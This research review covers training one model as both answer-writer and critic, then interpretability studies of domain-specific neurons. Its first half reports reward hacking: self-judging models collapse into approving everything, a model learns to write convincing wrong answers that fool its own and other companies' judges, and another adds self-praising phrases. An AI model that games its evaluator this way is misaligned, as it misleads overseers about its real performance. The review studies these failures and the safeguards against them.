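Engineers can train the same weights to write answers, as the actor, and to judge them, as the critic. This saves memory, and the model can use what it learns from one job in the other. But training for one job may make the model worse at the other. If the critic's scores serve as the actor's reward, the model can also get a higher reward just by judging more leniently.

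### Shared features and competing updates

Researchers ran into the milder of these problems in video games. An agent that learns from the screen has to recognise walls and enemies both to choose a move and to predict how many points will follow. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found that sharing the layers that do this recognising was crucial on Procgen, a set of 16 game environments. But the two jobs' updates interfered with each other, and a shared network more or less forces both to train on the same data the same number of times. One pass through the data was about right for the actor, while extra training on the critic's task kept helping up to about six passes.

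Their method alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the actor and the critic have separate networks and learn separately. In the auxiliary phase, the actor's network also learns to predict the critic's targets, by minimising

½(V − V_target)² + β · KL(old policy, new policy)

Here V is the value predicted by an extra output on the actor's network, and the KL term measures how far the actor's choices have moved since the phase began. The network therefore learns features useful to a critic without changing its behaviour much. The agent learned faster than with PPO in nearly every game. The auxiliary phase came after every 32 policy updates by default, and running it too often made the results worse.

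A version that used one network as both actor and critic did almost as well as the version with two. During the policy phase, the program blocked the critic's updates from reaching the shared layers, and it let them through during the auxiliary phase. The timing of the updates therefore mattered more than having two sets of weights. In both versions, the score came from the game, and nothing the agent learned could change how many points a move was worth.

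### A model that marks its own checklist

Many requests to a language model have no equivalent of a game's score. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) aimed to train a model to follow instructions with several requirements. They used DeepSeek-R1 to turn each request into a checklist of yes/no questions, usually five to eight. If the request is for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the questions are whether there are three bullet points, whether each is about Paris, and whether the answer avoids the word. A verifier, which can be the model being trained or another language model, answers each question separately. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of questions answered yes, so an answer with four bullet points that meets the other two requirements gets 2/3 instead of zero.

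Averaging several verdicts makes the reward less noisy. If the verifier's errors on K questions are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), which is 0.25 for one question and about 0.03 for eight. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and partial credit also rewards incomplete answers. But smaller questions seem easier to judge. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judged whole answers, it accepted only 48% of those that met every requirement. When it judged one requirement at a time, it accepted 87% of the requirements that were met, and it was also slightly better at rejecting failures.

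Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length limits and forbidden words. The program scored the final test but supplied no rewards in the checklist runs, so the researchers could compare the verifier's rewards with the model's actual performance.

| Critic during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
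|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Checking program | 500 | 88.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Starting model, kept fixed | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |

When the model was its own critic and had no safeguards, its measured reward rose while its real performance fell by 19 points. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. Reward can rise because the answers improve or because the critic accepts answers more often, and when both jobs use the same weights, the training objective doesn't distinguish between these causes. The model's judgement is also likely to be most overconfident on the kinds of answer it most readily writes, which makes the problem worse.

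The size of the drop in score is slightly surprising, because a verifier that approved everything would give GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences. Suppose seven out of eight answers get full marks and the eighth is wrongly failed on one item of an eight-item checklist. Its reward is 0.875, but its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had failed every item. A nearly useless verifier could therefore keep updating the model in random directions. This may explain some of the damage, along with any period in which the verifier gave worse answers higher scores.

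The safeguards have three parts. The verifier answers each question several times, and the program uses the share of yes votes. The model also trains as a verifier, partly on "gold" examples with known labels and partly on its own recent answers, which get a label only if at least 75% or at most 37.5% of the votes are yes. Finally, a penalty makes yes votes less likely on answers that failed at least one item. The combined objective is

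J = J_gen + λᵥ J_ver − λₚ J_part

where J_gen is the reward for answers, J_ver is the reward for correct verdicts, and J_part is the rate of yes votes on the failed answers. The penalty is crude, because an answer that fails one requirement may have met all the others, and it discourages those correct yes votes too. This could be why a heavy penalty did worse. With gold examples and three votes per question, the model scored 74.8% when λₚ was 0.5 and 75.6% when it was 0.1. Adding its own recent answers raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%.

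These safeguarded runs lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so the safeguards may have delayed the collapse rather than prevented it. The gain was also smaller, at 3 points compared with 11 when GPT-OSS-120B was the critic. The safeguards depend on gold labels, so some of the information about what was correct had to come from outside the model.

### Did the actor rewrite its critic?

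Soft-SVeRL's collapse looks like the wireheading that Byrnes predicted, with the actor pushing up its own critic's scores, but it helps to write out how the expected reward changes with the weights:

∇E[R] = E[R ∇log π] + E[∇R]

Here π is the probability of an answer and R is the score the critic gives it. The term E[R ∇log π] makes high-scoring answers more likely, and E[∇R] raises the scores of answers the model already writes. Byrnes's argument is about the second term, which the usual form of GRPO omits because it treats rewards as fixed numbers. Updating the actor may still change the critic, because they share weights, but GRPO does not specifically train the critic to be more lenient.

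A rising reward and a falling test score aren't enough to tell which of these happened, since both can also appear when the critic is a separate network, as they did with R1's helpfulness model. In the run where the critic was a fixed copy of the starting model, the test score stayed the same. This suggests that changes to the critic caused much of the drop, although that run was also half as long.

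An actor can still learn to fool a critic that doesn't change. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems with its reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. The model judged its own answers and was trained to favour the ones it accepted over the ones it rejected. After two rounds, it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy hadn't improved. On a subset of the problems, the original, untrained judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. The judge was the same both times, so the rise came from the model learning to write more convincing wrong answers.

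The same answers also misled judges from other companies. Llama accepted 57% of wrong answers, up from 48%, and Gemma accepted 92%, up from 76%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree didn't solve the problem, since 55% of the wrong answers were still accepted by all three. But when Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the judge's approval stayed about level and accuracy rose by three points.

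Self-judging doesn't always end in collapse, and the conditions in this experiment were unusually favourable to cheating. With reasoning switched on, the model got 84% of a related set of problems right, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points, because there were few wrong answers left to approve. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, approval rose significantly in three of five runs. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model trained on its own judgements of open-ended answers did nearly as well as when much larger models judged the answers.

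Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was marking. When the judge was just told to recompute the answer, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers, and writing its own answer first cut this to 1.2%. When Zhou took the training reward from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the actor's answer, false approvals stayed at zero, but accuracy stayed flat. This is encouraging for shared weights, but the judge was much better at the problems than the actor. It could solve 93% of them, while the actor, with its reasoning switched off, got 20% right. On programming problems, a small judge that got most of the answers wrong itself did slightly worse at judging when it had to commit to an answer first.

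### Learning to judge with an answer key

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained one set of weights to judge its own answers, but used an answer key to determine which answers were correct. The model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a program compared them with the key. The model then judged an answer and earned a reward if its verdict agreed with the program's. Half of the answers it judged in each batch were correct, so a model that always judged answers correct would earn only half the possible reward.

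The researchers gave some models 1,000 steps of this training and others 1,000 steps of ordinary problem-solving training. They tested how well each model solved six sets of mathematics problems and judged solutions written by another model.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
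|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models rewarded only for judging solutions could solve about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote less, with the 7B model averaging 1,152 tokens per answer instead of 4,458. Chen and colleagues suggest that models that judge better do less unproductive checking. As evidence, they gave the models partial solutions with deliberate mistakes, and the one trained to judge was much better at recovering from them.

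Matching the models trained to solve may have been easy, though, since neither kind of training added much in a separate test. In that test, the 1.5B model took a vote among its answers to MATH500 problems and scored 52.2% before any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. The paper's other main claim, that learning to solve doesn't improve judging, holds for the two smaller models. But the 7B model's judging improved by 4.4 points after training to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to judge.

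Chen and colleagues also trained models on both solving and judging. When every training step mixed the two, the 7B model solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 38.9% after training on solving alone. When training alternated between periods of each, it solved 40.3%. Alternating also beat mixing in the two smaller models, by about one point and one and a half points. The differences are small, but they fit what Cobbe and colleagues found in video games, where the actor and the critic could share a network if training alternated between them.

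### Keeping the verifier honest in DeepSeekMath-V2

Most proofs can't be checked against an answer key, so DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company later trained a model, the verifier, to grade them. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally wrong). The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict its score, and its reward was one minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

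This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the reasons. The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's criticisms too, and used these ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the faults exist. They multiplied the reward for accurate scoring by the reward for valid criticisms, so a correct score with invented faults earned little. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

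The model that writes the proofs had a similar problem. When the researchers prompted it to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They changed its reward to

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of its reasons)

with a reward of zero if the format is wrong. The table shows the results when the reasons are sound.

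| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets the most reward for writing a correct proof and grading it as correct, but it also gets some reward for grading a failed proof as wrong. If a proof is either perfect or worthless, giving it full marks earns more reward on average than giving it zero only when the proof is more likely right than wrong, so a model that always praised its own work would lose reward.

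In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first, then initialised the proof writer from its weights and trained the writer against the verifier. The writer could inherit what the verifier had learned, but its updates didn't change the copy marking its proofs. Before the next round, they merged both abilities into one set of weights and started the new verifier from there. The final model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own marking.

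In the last two rounds of training, however, the system produced all the new labels automatically. It checked each proof many times, giving full marks if no check found a genuine fault and a lower score if enough checks agreed on a fault and the meta-verification confirmed it. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with the experts' judgements. But if every check misses a mistake, the system labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept the mistake. The automatic labels can extend what the experts taught the model, but they are poorly suited to correcting a kind of mistake that all the checks miss.

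### A critic that adds one per cent

Engineers can also leave the generator unchanged and add a small critic to it. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks, not necessarily from left to right. The critic, DiVR, runs the generator's own network with frozen weights. It adds an adapter, which is a set of small adjustments used only for judging, and a scoring head that turns the result into a probability of success. Together they are about 1% of the network's size.

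The researchers trained the critic on the generator's own answers to 2,000 mathematics problems, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. During generation, the generator fills in one 32-token block at a time, and the critic scores the unfinished text. If the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four alternatives for that block, and the system keeps the original unless an alternative scores higher. The table compares different critics in this procedure, using a generator that solves 68.7% of the problems without a critic.

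| Critic | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Prompting the generator to say whether its work is correct | 67.9% |
| The generator's confidence in its tokens | 72.2% |
| Scoring head only, no adapter | 74.2% |
| Scoring head and adapter | 78.8% |

Prompting the generator produced no useful signal, but training a small head on the same frozen network did. The network's activations evidently held some information about whether the answer would be right that the generator's yes/no replies didn't reflect. The adapter then made this information easier to use. The critic also helped on Countdown puzzles, which it hadn't trained on, raising the score from 35.6% to 47.2%.

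DiVR's critic is only partly modular. An engineer can remove its adapter and head and get back exactly the same generator, but damage to the shared network would probably harm both roles. The generator also never trains on the critic's scores, so DiVR avoids the hardest test, which is whether the generator learns to exploit them. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) does train its generator using a critic. The critic starts as a copy of the generator and first learns to predict the final reward from unfinished answers. The researchers then freeze everything in the critic except its scoring head while the generator trains.

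### Which separation was necessary?

Two of these experiments come close to separating the possible explanations. Chen and colleagues mixed solving and judging in every step, so the roles shared all their weights and changed at the same time, but an answer key marked both. Neither role collapsed, and the worst result was a loss of 1.7 points, so sharing weights didn't ruin the critic when it was trained against an answer key. Zhou also trained a Qwen model with Llama as its judge. The two shared no weights, but the judge had no answer key, and after training its approval rate exceeded the Qwen model's accuracy by 40 points. Separate weights therefore weren't enough to keep the critic reliable.

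Separating the actor from the source of truth therefore mattered most. That source doesn't have to be perfect or cover everything. GPT-OSS-120B made many mistakes as a judge but still raised Command R7B's score by 11 points. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how software and other environments will respond, uses a rule-based program for only part of the reward. That part gives training a stable reference when the model learns to raise its score by adding phrases that praise its own predictions.

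Separate updates mostly made learning more efficient, by a few points in Chen and colleagues' experiments and by more in video games. The difference between Soft-SVeRL's fixed and changing critics suggests that separate updates matter more when the critic's scores are the reward. Separate weights were the least important, and DiVR worked with only about 1% of its weights separate. A different model can still be useful as a critic if it contains knowledge the actor lacks. The fixed copy of Command R7B was unaffected by its actor's updates, but the actor learned nothing from it because the copy was no better at recognising a good answer.

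## Separate neurons for language, formal, social and physical reasoning

In those training experiments, engineers decided which weights would be used to write answers and which to judge them. Training might also divide a network's work among different neurons without anyone planning it. In August 2026, Han and colleagues reported such a division in six large language models. They concluded that the models develop the same modular organisation as the human brain, with largely separate neurons for language and for formal, social and physical reasoning. Their evidence is good for a small number of very influential neurons but much weaker for the rest of the network.

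### From two kinds of competence to four domains

The idea of separating language from other kinds of reasoning comes from neuroscience. People with damage confined to the brain's language regions can have great trouble with words and grammar but still do arithmetic, reason and work out what someone else believes. Brain scans of healthy people show that these regions respond more to sentences than to sums, music or computer code.

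Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, used this evidence to distinguish two abilities. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, as in following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes knowledge (for example, to follow "France, whose capital," with "Paris"), reasoning and social understanding. They thought language models had become good at formal but not functional competence, and would need to be modular to succeed at real-life language use, though they conceded that a system without modules could in theory behave the same way.

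*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the distinction needs more justification, and that language and thought may develop together even if they use separate mechanisms in adults.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, searched for a language module with a test that neuroscientists use on people. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND", and recorded the running vector after every block. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, this gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or units. They selected the 1% of units that responded most reliably to sentences over non-words and set them to zero. Mistral 7B, which normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", then wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Removing the same number of random units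 did not cause this kind of damage. They found such language units in all ten models they damaged.

The results for reasoning were mixed. The researchers looked for units specialised for demanding thought by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and only three of the ten models seemed to have them. They looked for units specialised for understanding other minds by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs, and only four models seemed to have those.

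Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubted even the language result. Transformers contain a few outlier units whose values can be 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer, and disturbing them can break the whole network. Hanna and colleagues argued that the sentence test may have selected these units. A random 1% of units would contain few of them, so the comparison with random units doesn't rule this out. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a t-test, which accounts for variability, so a unit wouldn't be selected just for having large values.

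The more serious problem is that AlKhamissi and colleagues couldn't show that other abilities survived the damage. They acknowledged that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task given in words. In people, by contrast, damage to the brain's language areas can leave arithmetic intact.

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between a network's components that can do a task without the rest. To find one for choosing "are" over "is", they compared the network's activity on "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and ranked the connections by their effect on the choice. They then kept the fewest top-ranked connections that recovered 85% of the network's performance while the others carried activity from the contrasting sentence. They did this for formal and functional tasks in five models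 with 2 to 8 billion weights.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap between circuits | Median performance recovered by one task's circuit on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 15% | 11% |
| Both functional | 11% | 14% |
| One of each | 11% | 1% or 5%, depending on the direction |

The formal tasks shared only slightly more connections with each other than with functional tasks, so there was no single language circuit. But circuits did somewhat better on tasks of their own kind, formal or functional, which suggests a weak separation. Every circuit included all of the network's feed-forward layers. If those layers are specialised, the specialisation must be inside them, where Han and colleagues looked.

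### Finding the neurons behind a sum

Han and colleagues divided functional competence further, because neuroscientists have linked different kinds of reasoning to different brain networks. Their 46 tasks cover four domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Choosing "stand" or "stands" after "The actresses" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | Arithmetic, logic, and predicting what a short program will print |
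| Physical reasoning | 9 | Deciding whether a rubber duck floats or sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Deciding how Ali feels after winning a competition |

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ in one relevant respect and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs it got right in both versions, and dropped any task where fewer than 60% of the pairs passed.

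They could have swapped each neuron's activation between the two versions and watched what happened to the answer. But Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with 29,568 feed-forward neurons each, or about 2.4 million in total, and each swap needs its own run. They used attribution patching instead, which estimates the effect of every swap at once from one run on each version and one calculation of gradients:

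attributionᵢ = (zᵢ on 86 + 15 − zᵢ on 86 + 16) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and L is the network's score for the answer 101 minus its score for 102. The gradient ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which L changes with zᵢ. The table shows three invented neurons.

| Neuron | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
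| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |

Neuron A responds differently to the two sums and affects the answer, so it gets a high score. Neuron B also responds differently but has no effect on the answer, so it scores zero. Neuron C affects the answer but has the same activation in both versions, so it scores zero too, even though it would be essential if it detected that the problem is an addition, as it might. Only a pair that changed the plus sign would reveal it. Attribution patching therefore finds neurons that carry the difference between two versions, but can miss neurons that both versions need.

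### How much the tasks share

For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and took the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

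An overlap of 12.9% means that each set shares about 23% of its neurons with the other, so more than three-quarters of a task's top neurons differ even from those of a typical task in its own domain. Tasks from different domains share about 6%. Two sets chosen at random would share about 0.1%, so the domains are far from completely separate. (The random figure is a little too low as a baseline, because most of the top neurons are in the same middle and later layers.)

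The researchers then tested whether the neurons affected performance. They took the top neurons for one task, such as sums in digits, and had the model do another, such as sums in words. During the second task, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones they would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

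| Domain of the altered neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

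These are double dissociations. Altering language neurons harms language and spares reasoning, while altering formal reasoning neurons does the reverse. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074). Altering neurons from other domains also lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop caused by altering social neurons.

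The overall averages make the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is in a typical domain. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the comparisons within domains. Eight of its tasks are addition, subtraction, multiplication or division in slightly different formats. If each domain counts equally, the loss within domains is 19 points instead of 25.9, but the loss in other domains is still only about 2.4.

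The same pattern appeared in every model. Overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as across them, and the loss of accuracy was 6.1 to 12.3 times as high. Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set its language neurons to zero, the model gave physically correct answers with mistakes in grammar. Setting its physical reasoning neurons to zero instead led it to write grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is only one example, and the researchers had to remove the top 5% of neurons to make the effect visible.

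### Could vocabulary or format explain the pattern?

Two tasks might share neurons because they share a vocabulary, even if they need different kinds of reasoning. Physical problems, for example, mention objects, while social problems mention people and feelings.

Han and colleagues first checked this with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. Guessing would get both versions of a problem right 25% of the time. GPT-2 scored 77% on language but only 3% to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning, because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but most of this difference came from language. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. The overall standardised effect size was 0.37, compared with at least 0.68 in the large models. That is roughly half as strong, not an order of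 magnitude weaker as the researchers describe it.

The comparison shows that the material doesn't automatically produce the four domains. But GPT-2 hardly distinguished the two versions of most reasoning problems, so attribution patching had few neurons to find. A model that can solve the problems might still group them partly by vocabulary.

The second check addresses this more directly. A program sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlap between their neurons. The groups matched the intended domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. When the program instead sorted the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, the best score was 0.39, using SBERT, a network that represents the meanings of sentences. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than tasks in different domains after the researchers adjusted for prompt similarity.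 The adjusted effect was smallest with SBERT, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for three simpler measures of similarity. So vocabulary and meaning probably explain some of the pattern, but not all.

Task format is harder to rule out as an explanation for the shared neurons. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a third case to label. Three of the nine social tasks also use a template with two solved examples. Some of the shared neurons might help to read a label off a template and have little to do with floating or bouncing. In formal reasoning, the researchers varied the format by posing arithmetic and logic problems in both words and symbols. They could also vary it in the other domains, for example by putting social problems into the physical template. If the neurons involved depended on the subject matter and not the template,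 the case for separate domains would be much stronger.

The language tasks have a similar problem, because five of the eight depend on singular and plural forms, including three versions of "this" and "these" with a noun. Some of what looks like a language module could be neurons for grammatical number.

### A small specialised set in a shared network

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with sets larger and smaller than the top 0.1%. In this table, the overlap figures are averages for all six models, and the accuracy figures are for Qwen2.5-32B.

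| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The domains become harder to separate as the sets of neurons get larger. Lowering accuracy in one domain by 43 points also lowers it in the others by almost 17. Some increase in overlap is inevitable, because larger sets drawn from the same network share more neurons by chance. But chance overlap doesn't explain the accuracy figures, which suggest that specialisation is concentrated in the most influential neurons.

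This may also explain why Hanna and colleagues found so little separation. Their circuits had to be complete enough to do most of a task alone, so they included many components that contributed little. The formal tasks overlapped by 15% with each other and 11% with functional tasks. At the 5% threshold, Han and colleagues' figures are 14.1% and 10.2%. The close match is partly luck, because the two studies measured different things in models of different sizes. But both results fit a network with a few specialised neurons for each domain and many components shared between domains.

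The size of the loss also depended on how the researchers changed the neurons. Giving a neuron its activation from the other version of the problem pushes the network towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered performance by 32.9 points within formal reasoning and 14.9 within physical reasoning. When the researchers instead used each neuron's average activation, which removes information without supplying false information, the losses were only 8.0 and 1.8 points. The domains still differed significantly, but the network still did physical reasoning fairly well without its supposed module for it, presumably because other neurons carried some of the same information. Han and colleagues also didn't test whether the selected neurons could do a task by themselves, as a circuit must.

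They also measured only feed-forward neurons, and only at the last token before the answer. This leaves out attention and most of the processing of the question, which probably explains why altering language neurons lowered scores on other tasks by only half a point, whereas the damage in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study disabled everything. A model has to interpret "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five" before it can add the numbers, but it does most of this before the last token. The language neurons in the new study seem to be mainly for choosing the right word or ending, which is a narrower task than interpreting language.

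Single neurons may not be the right unit, since a subspace can have a specialised function even if none of its neurons does.

### How closely do the domains match the brain?

Han and colleagues assigned each task to a domain according to the brain network they expected it to use, but many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. Research on people supports grouping computer code with mathematics, but the researchers grouped moral judgements and social roles with understanding other minds based on what that brain network does in general. Hanna and colleagues cite critics who dispute the networks themselves. Some think the case for the language network relies too heavily on brain scans, and others question whether formal and functional language use can be separated.

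A network could also be divided like the brain without working like it within each division. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a brain-imaging study of sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The study suggests that when meaning depends on word order, language models organise it differently from people.

Other studies emphasise connections over separation. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* reports that language models lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems, and that their clusters of modules partly resemble the more distributed organisation of bird and small mammal brains. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) find that the middle layers of language models form a "synergistic core", in which the parts together carry information that they don't carry separately.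 Han and colleagues' reasoning neurons are mostly in the middle and later layers. Both results can be true, because separate neurons can hold the facts about a bullet's path and a suspect's motive while later layers combine them.

Han and colleagues' six models all came out between July 2024 and March 2025, and none is a reasoning model, though the paper describes them as state of the art. They also had to answer immediately, with no written working. Hanna and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits a model already has, so the domains might survive in newer models. But the long reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model is a much bigger change than the fine-tuning in those studies, and a model that writes out its working can use different domains one after another.

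The paper is recent and doesn't seem to have a published rebuttal yet. Published criticisms of the earlier studies apply to it only in part, because Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by how active they were. This was an improvement, because a neuron's activity can be a poor guide to its effect. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes neurons that responded mainly to one human language but had almost no language-specific effect when researchers intervened on them directly.

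### Energy or interference?

One explanation for modules in the brain is that they save energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and it uses less if only a few neurons are active at a time. Giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to do this. But a language model's training doesn't penalise having many neurons active, and the network does the same calculations however many are active. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that saving energy isn't necessary for specialisation, although it may still have shaped the brain.

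They suggest that the cause is interference, which can occur during processing or learning. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to eliminate suspects by logic, infer their motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons carried all of this at once, the signals could blur together. During learning, if two abilities use the same neurons, an update that improves one may worsen the other. Separate neurons would reduce both problems.

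Interference is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't test it, and ruling out another explanation doesn't establish it. A simpler explanation is that the tasks depend on different information. The neurons that matter most for choosing "are" over "is" would probably differ from those that matter most for deciding whether a duck floats, even if mixing the two tasks did no harm.

If processing interference causes domains to separate, the domains a model often has to use together should also be the most separate. Language fits this prediction well, since every other domain needs it and it overlaps least with them (1.0%). A better test would be to train several small models on the same material, mixing the domains within each passage for some models and keeping them in separate passages for others. If the explanation is right, the models trained on mixed passages should separate the domains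 more.

Han and colleagues also compare the shared organisation of brains and language models to traits that evolved independently, such as wings in birds and bats. If two very different processes produce the same design, the design is probably useful. But brains and language models aren't fully independent, because people wrote the text that the models learned from. People also tend to write about arithmetic and friendship in different places, so a network could pick up some of the division from the text. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence for a general law of intelligence than a similar result from a system that had never learned from people would be.

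### Modules by domain, not by role

Han and colleagues report modules for domains like language and social reasoning, rather than for roles like proposing and judging answers. Some of their tasks require the model to produce an answer, such as a sum, and others require it to judge something, such as whether a conclusion follows or an action is moral. But no task has the model propose an answer and then judge it.

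A module for a domain could cause the same error in a model's answer and in its check of that answer. If a model's physical reasoning neurons encode a mistake about rubber bands, and the model uses those neurons both to answer a question and to check the answer, it will probably fail to detect the mistake.

Interference between roles could in principle also lead a model to use separate neurons for each. But Chen and colleagues found that mixing solving and judging in every training step reduced performance only slightly. If that is typical, training may only weakly favour separate neurons for judging.

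## Specialised subspaces and shared components

Han and colleagues sorted single neurons by subject matter, which would miss a function that occupies a subspace. Searching for specialised parts of any kind also tends to miss parts that every task uses. Researchers reported both functions in subspaces and shared parts in 2026, so whether a language model looks modular depends a good deal on what they examine.

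### Three levels of modularity

In the earlier example of two neurons with activations 5 and 3, one function used their sum and another used their difference. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each function an axis of its own:

u = (5 + 3)/√2 = 5.66 and v = (5 − 3)/√2 = 1.41

Setting u to zero removes the sum and leaves the difference at 2. Setting v to zero and rotating back to the original axes gives activations of 4 and 4, so the difference is zero and the sum is still 8.

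A rotation keeps axes perpendicular, so it can't give two functions separate axes unless their directions are perpendicular too. Suppose two neurons have activations of 5 and 3, and one function uses the first neuron alone (5) while the other uses the sum (8). These directions are 45 degrees apart. Setting the first neuron to zero reduces the sum from 8 to 3, which harms both functions. A general linear map can use slanted axes, with p for the first neuron and q for the sum. Setting p to zero while keeping q at 8 gives activations of 0 and 8, which removes the first function's input and leaves the second's unchanged.

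Saha and colleagues test networks at these three levels. Their program first tries to sort the neurons into groups, then to rotate the axes, and finally to stretch and slant them within a limit. At each level, it divides the activity into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. A network that is modular by neuron is also modular at the other two levels, but the reverse isn't true.

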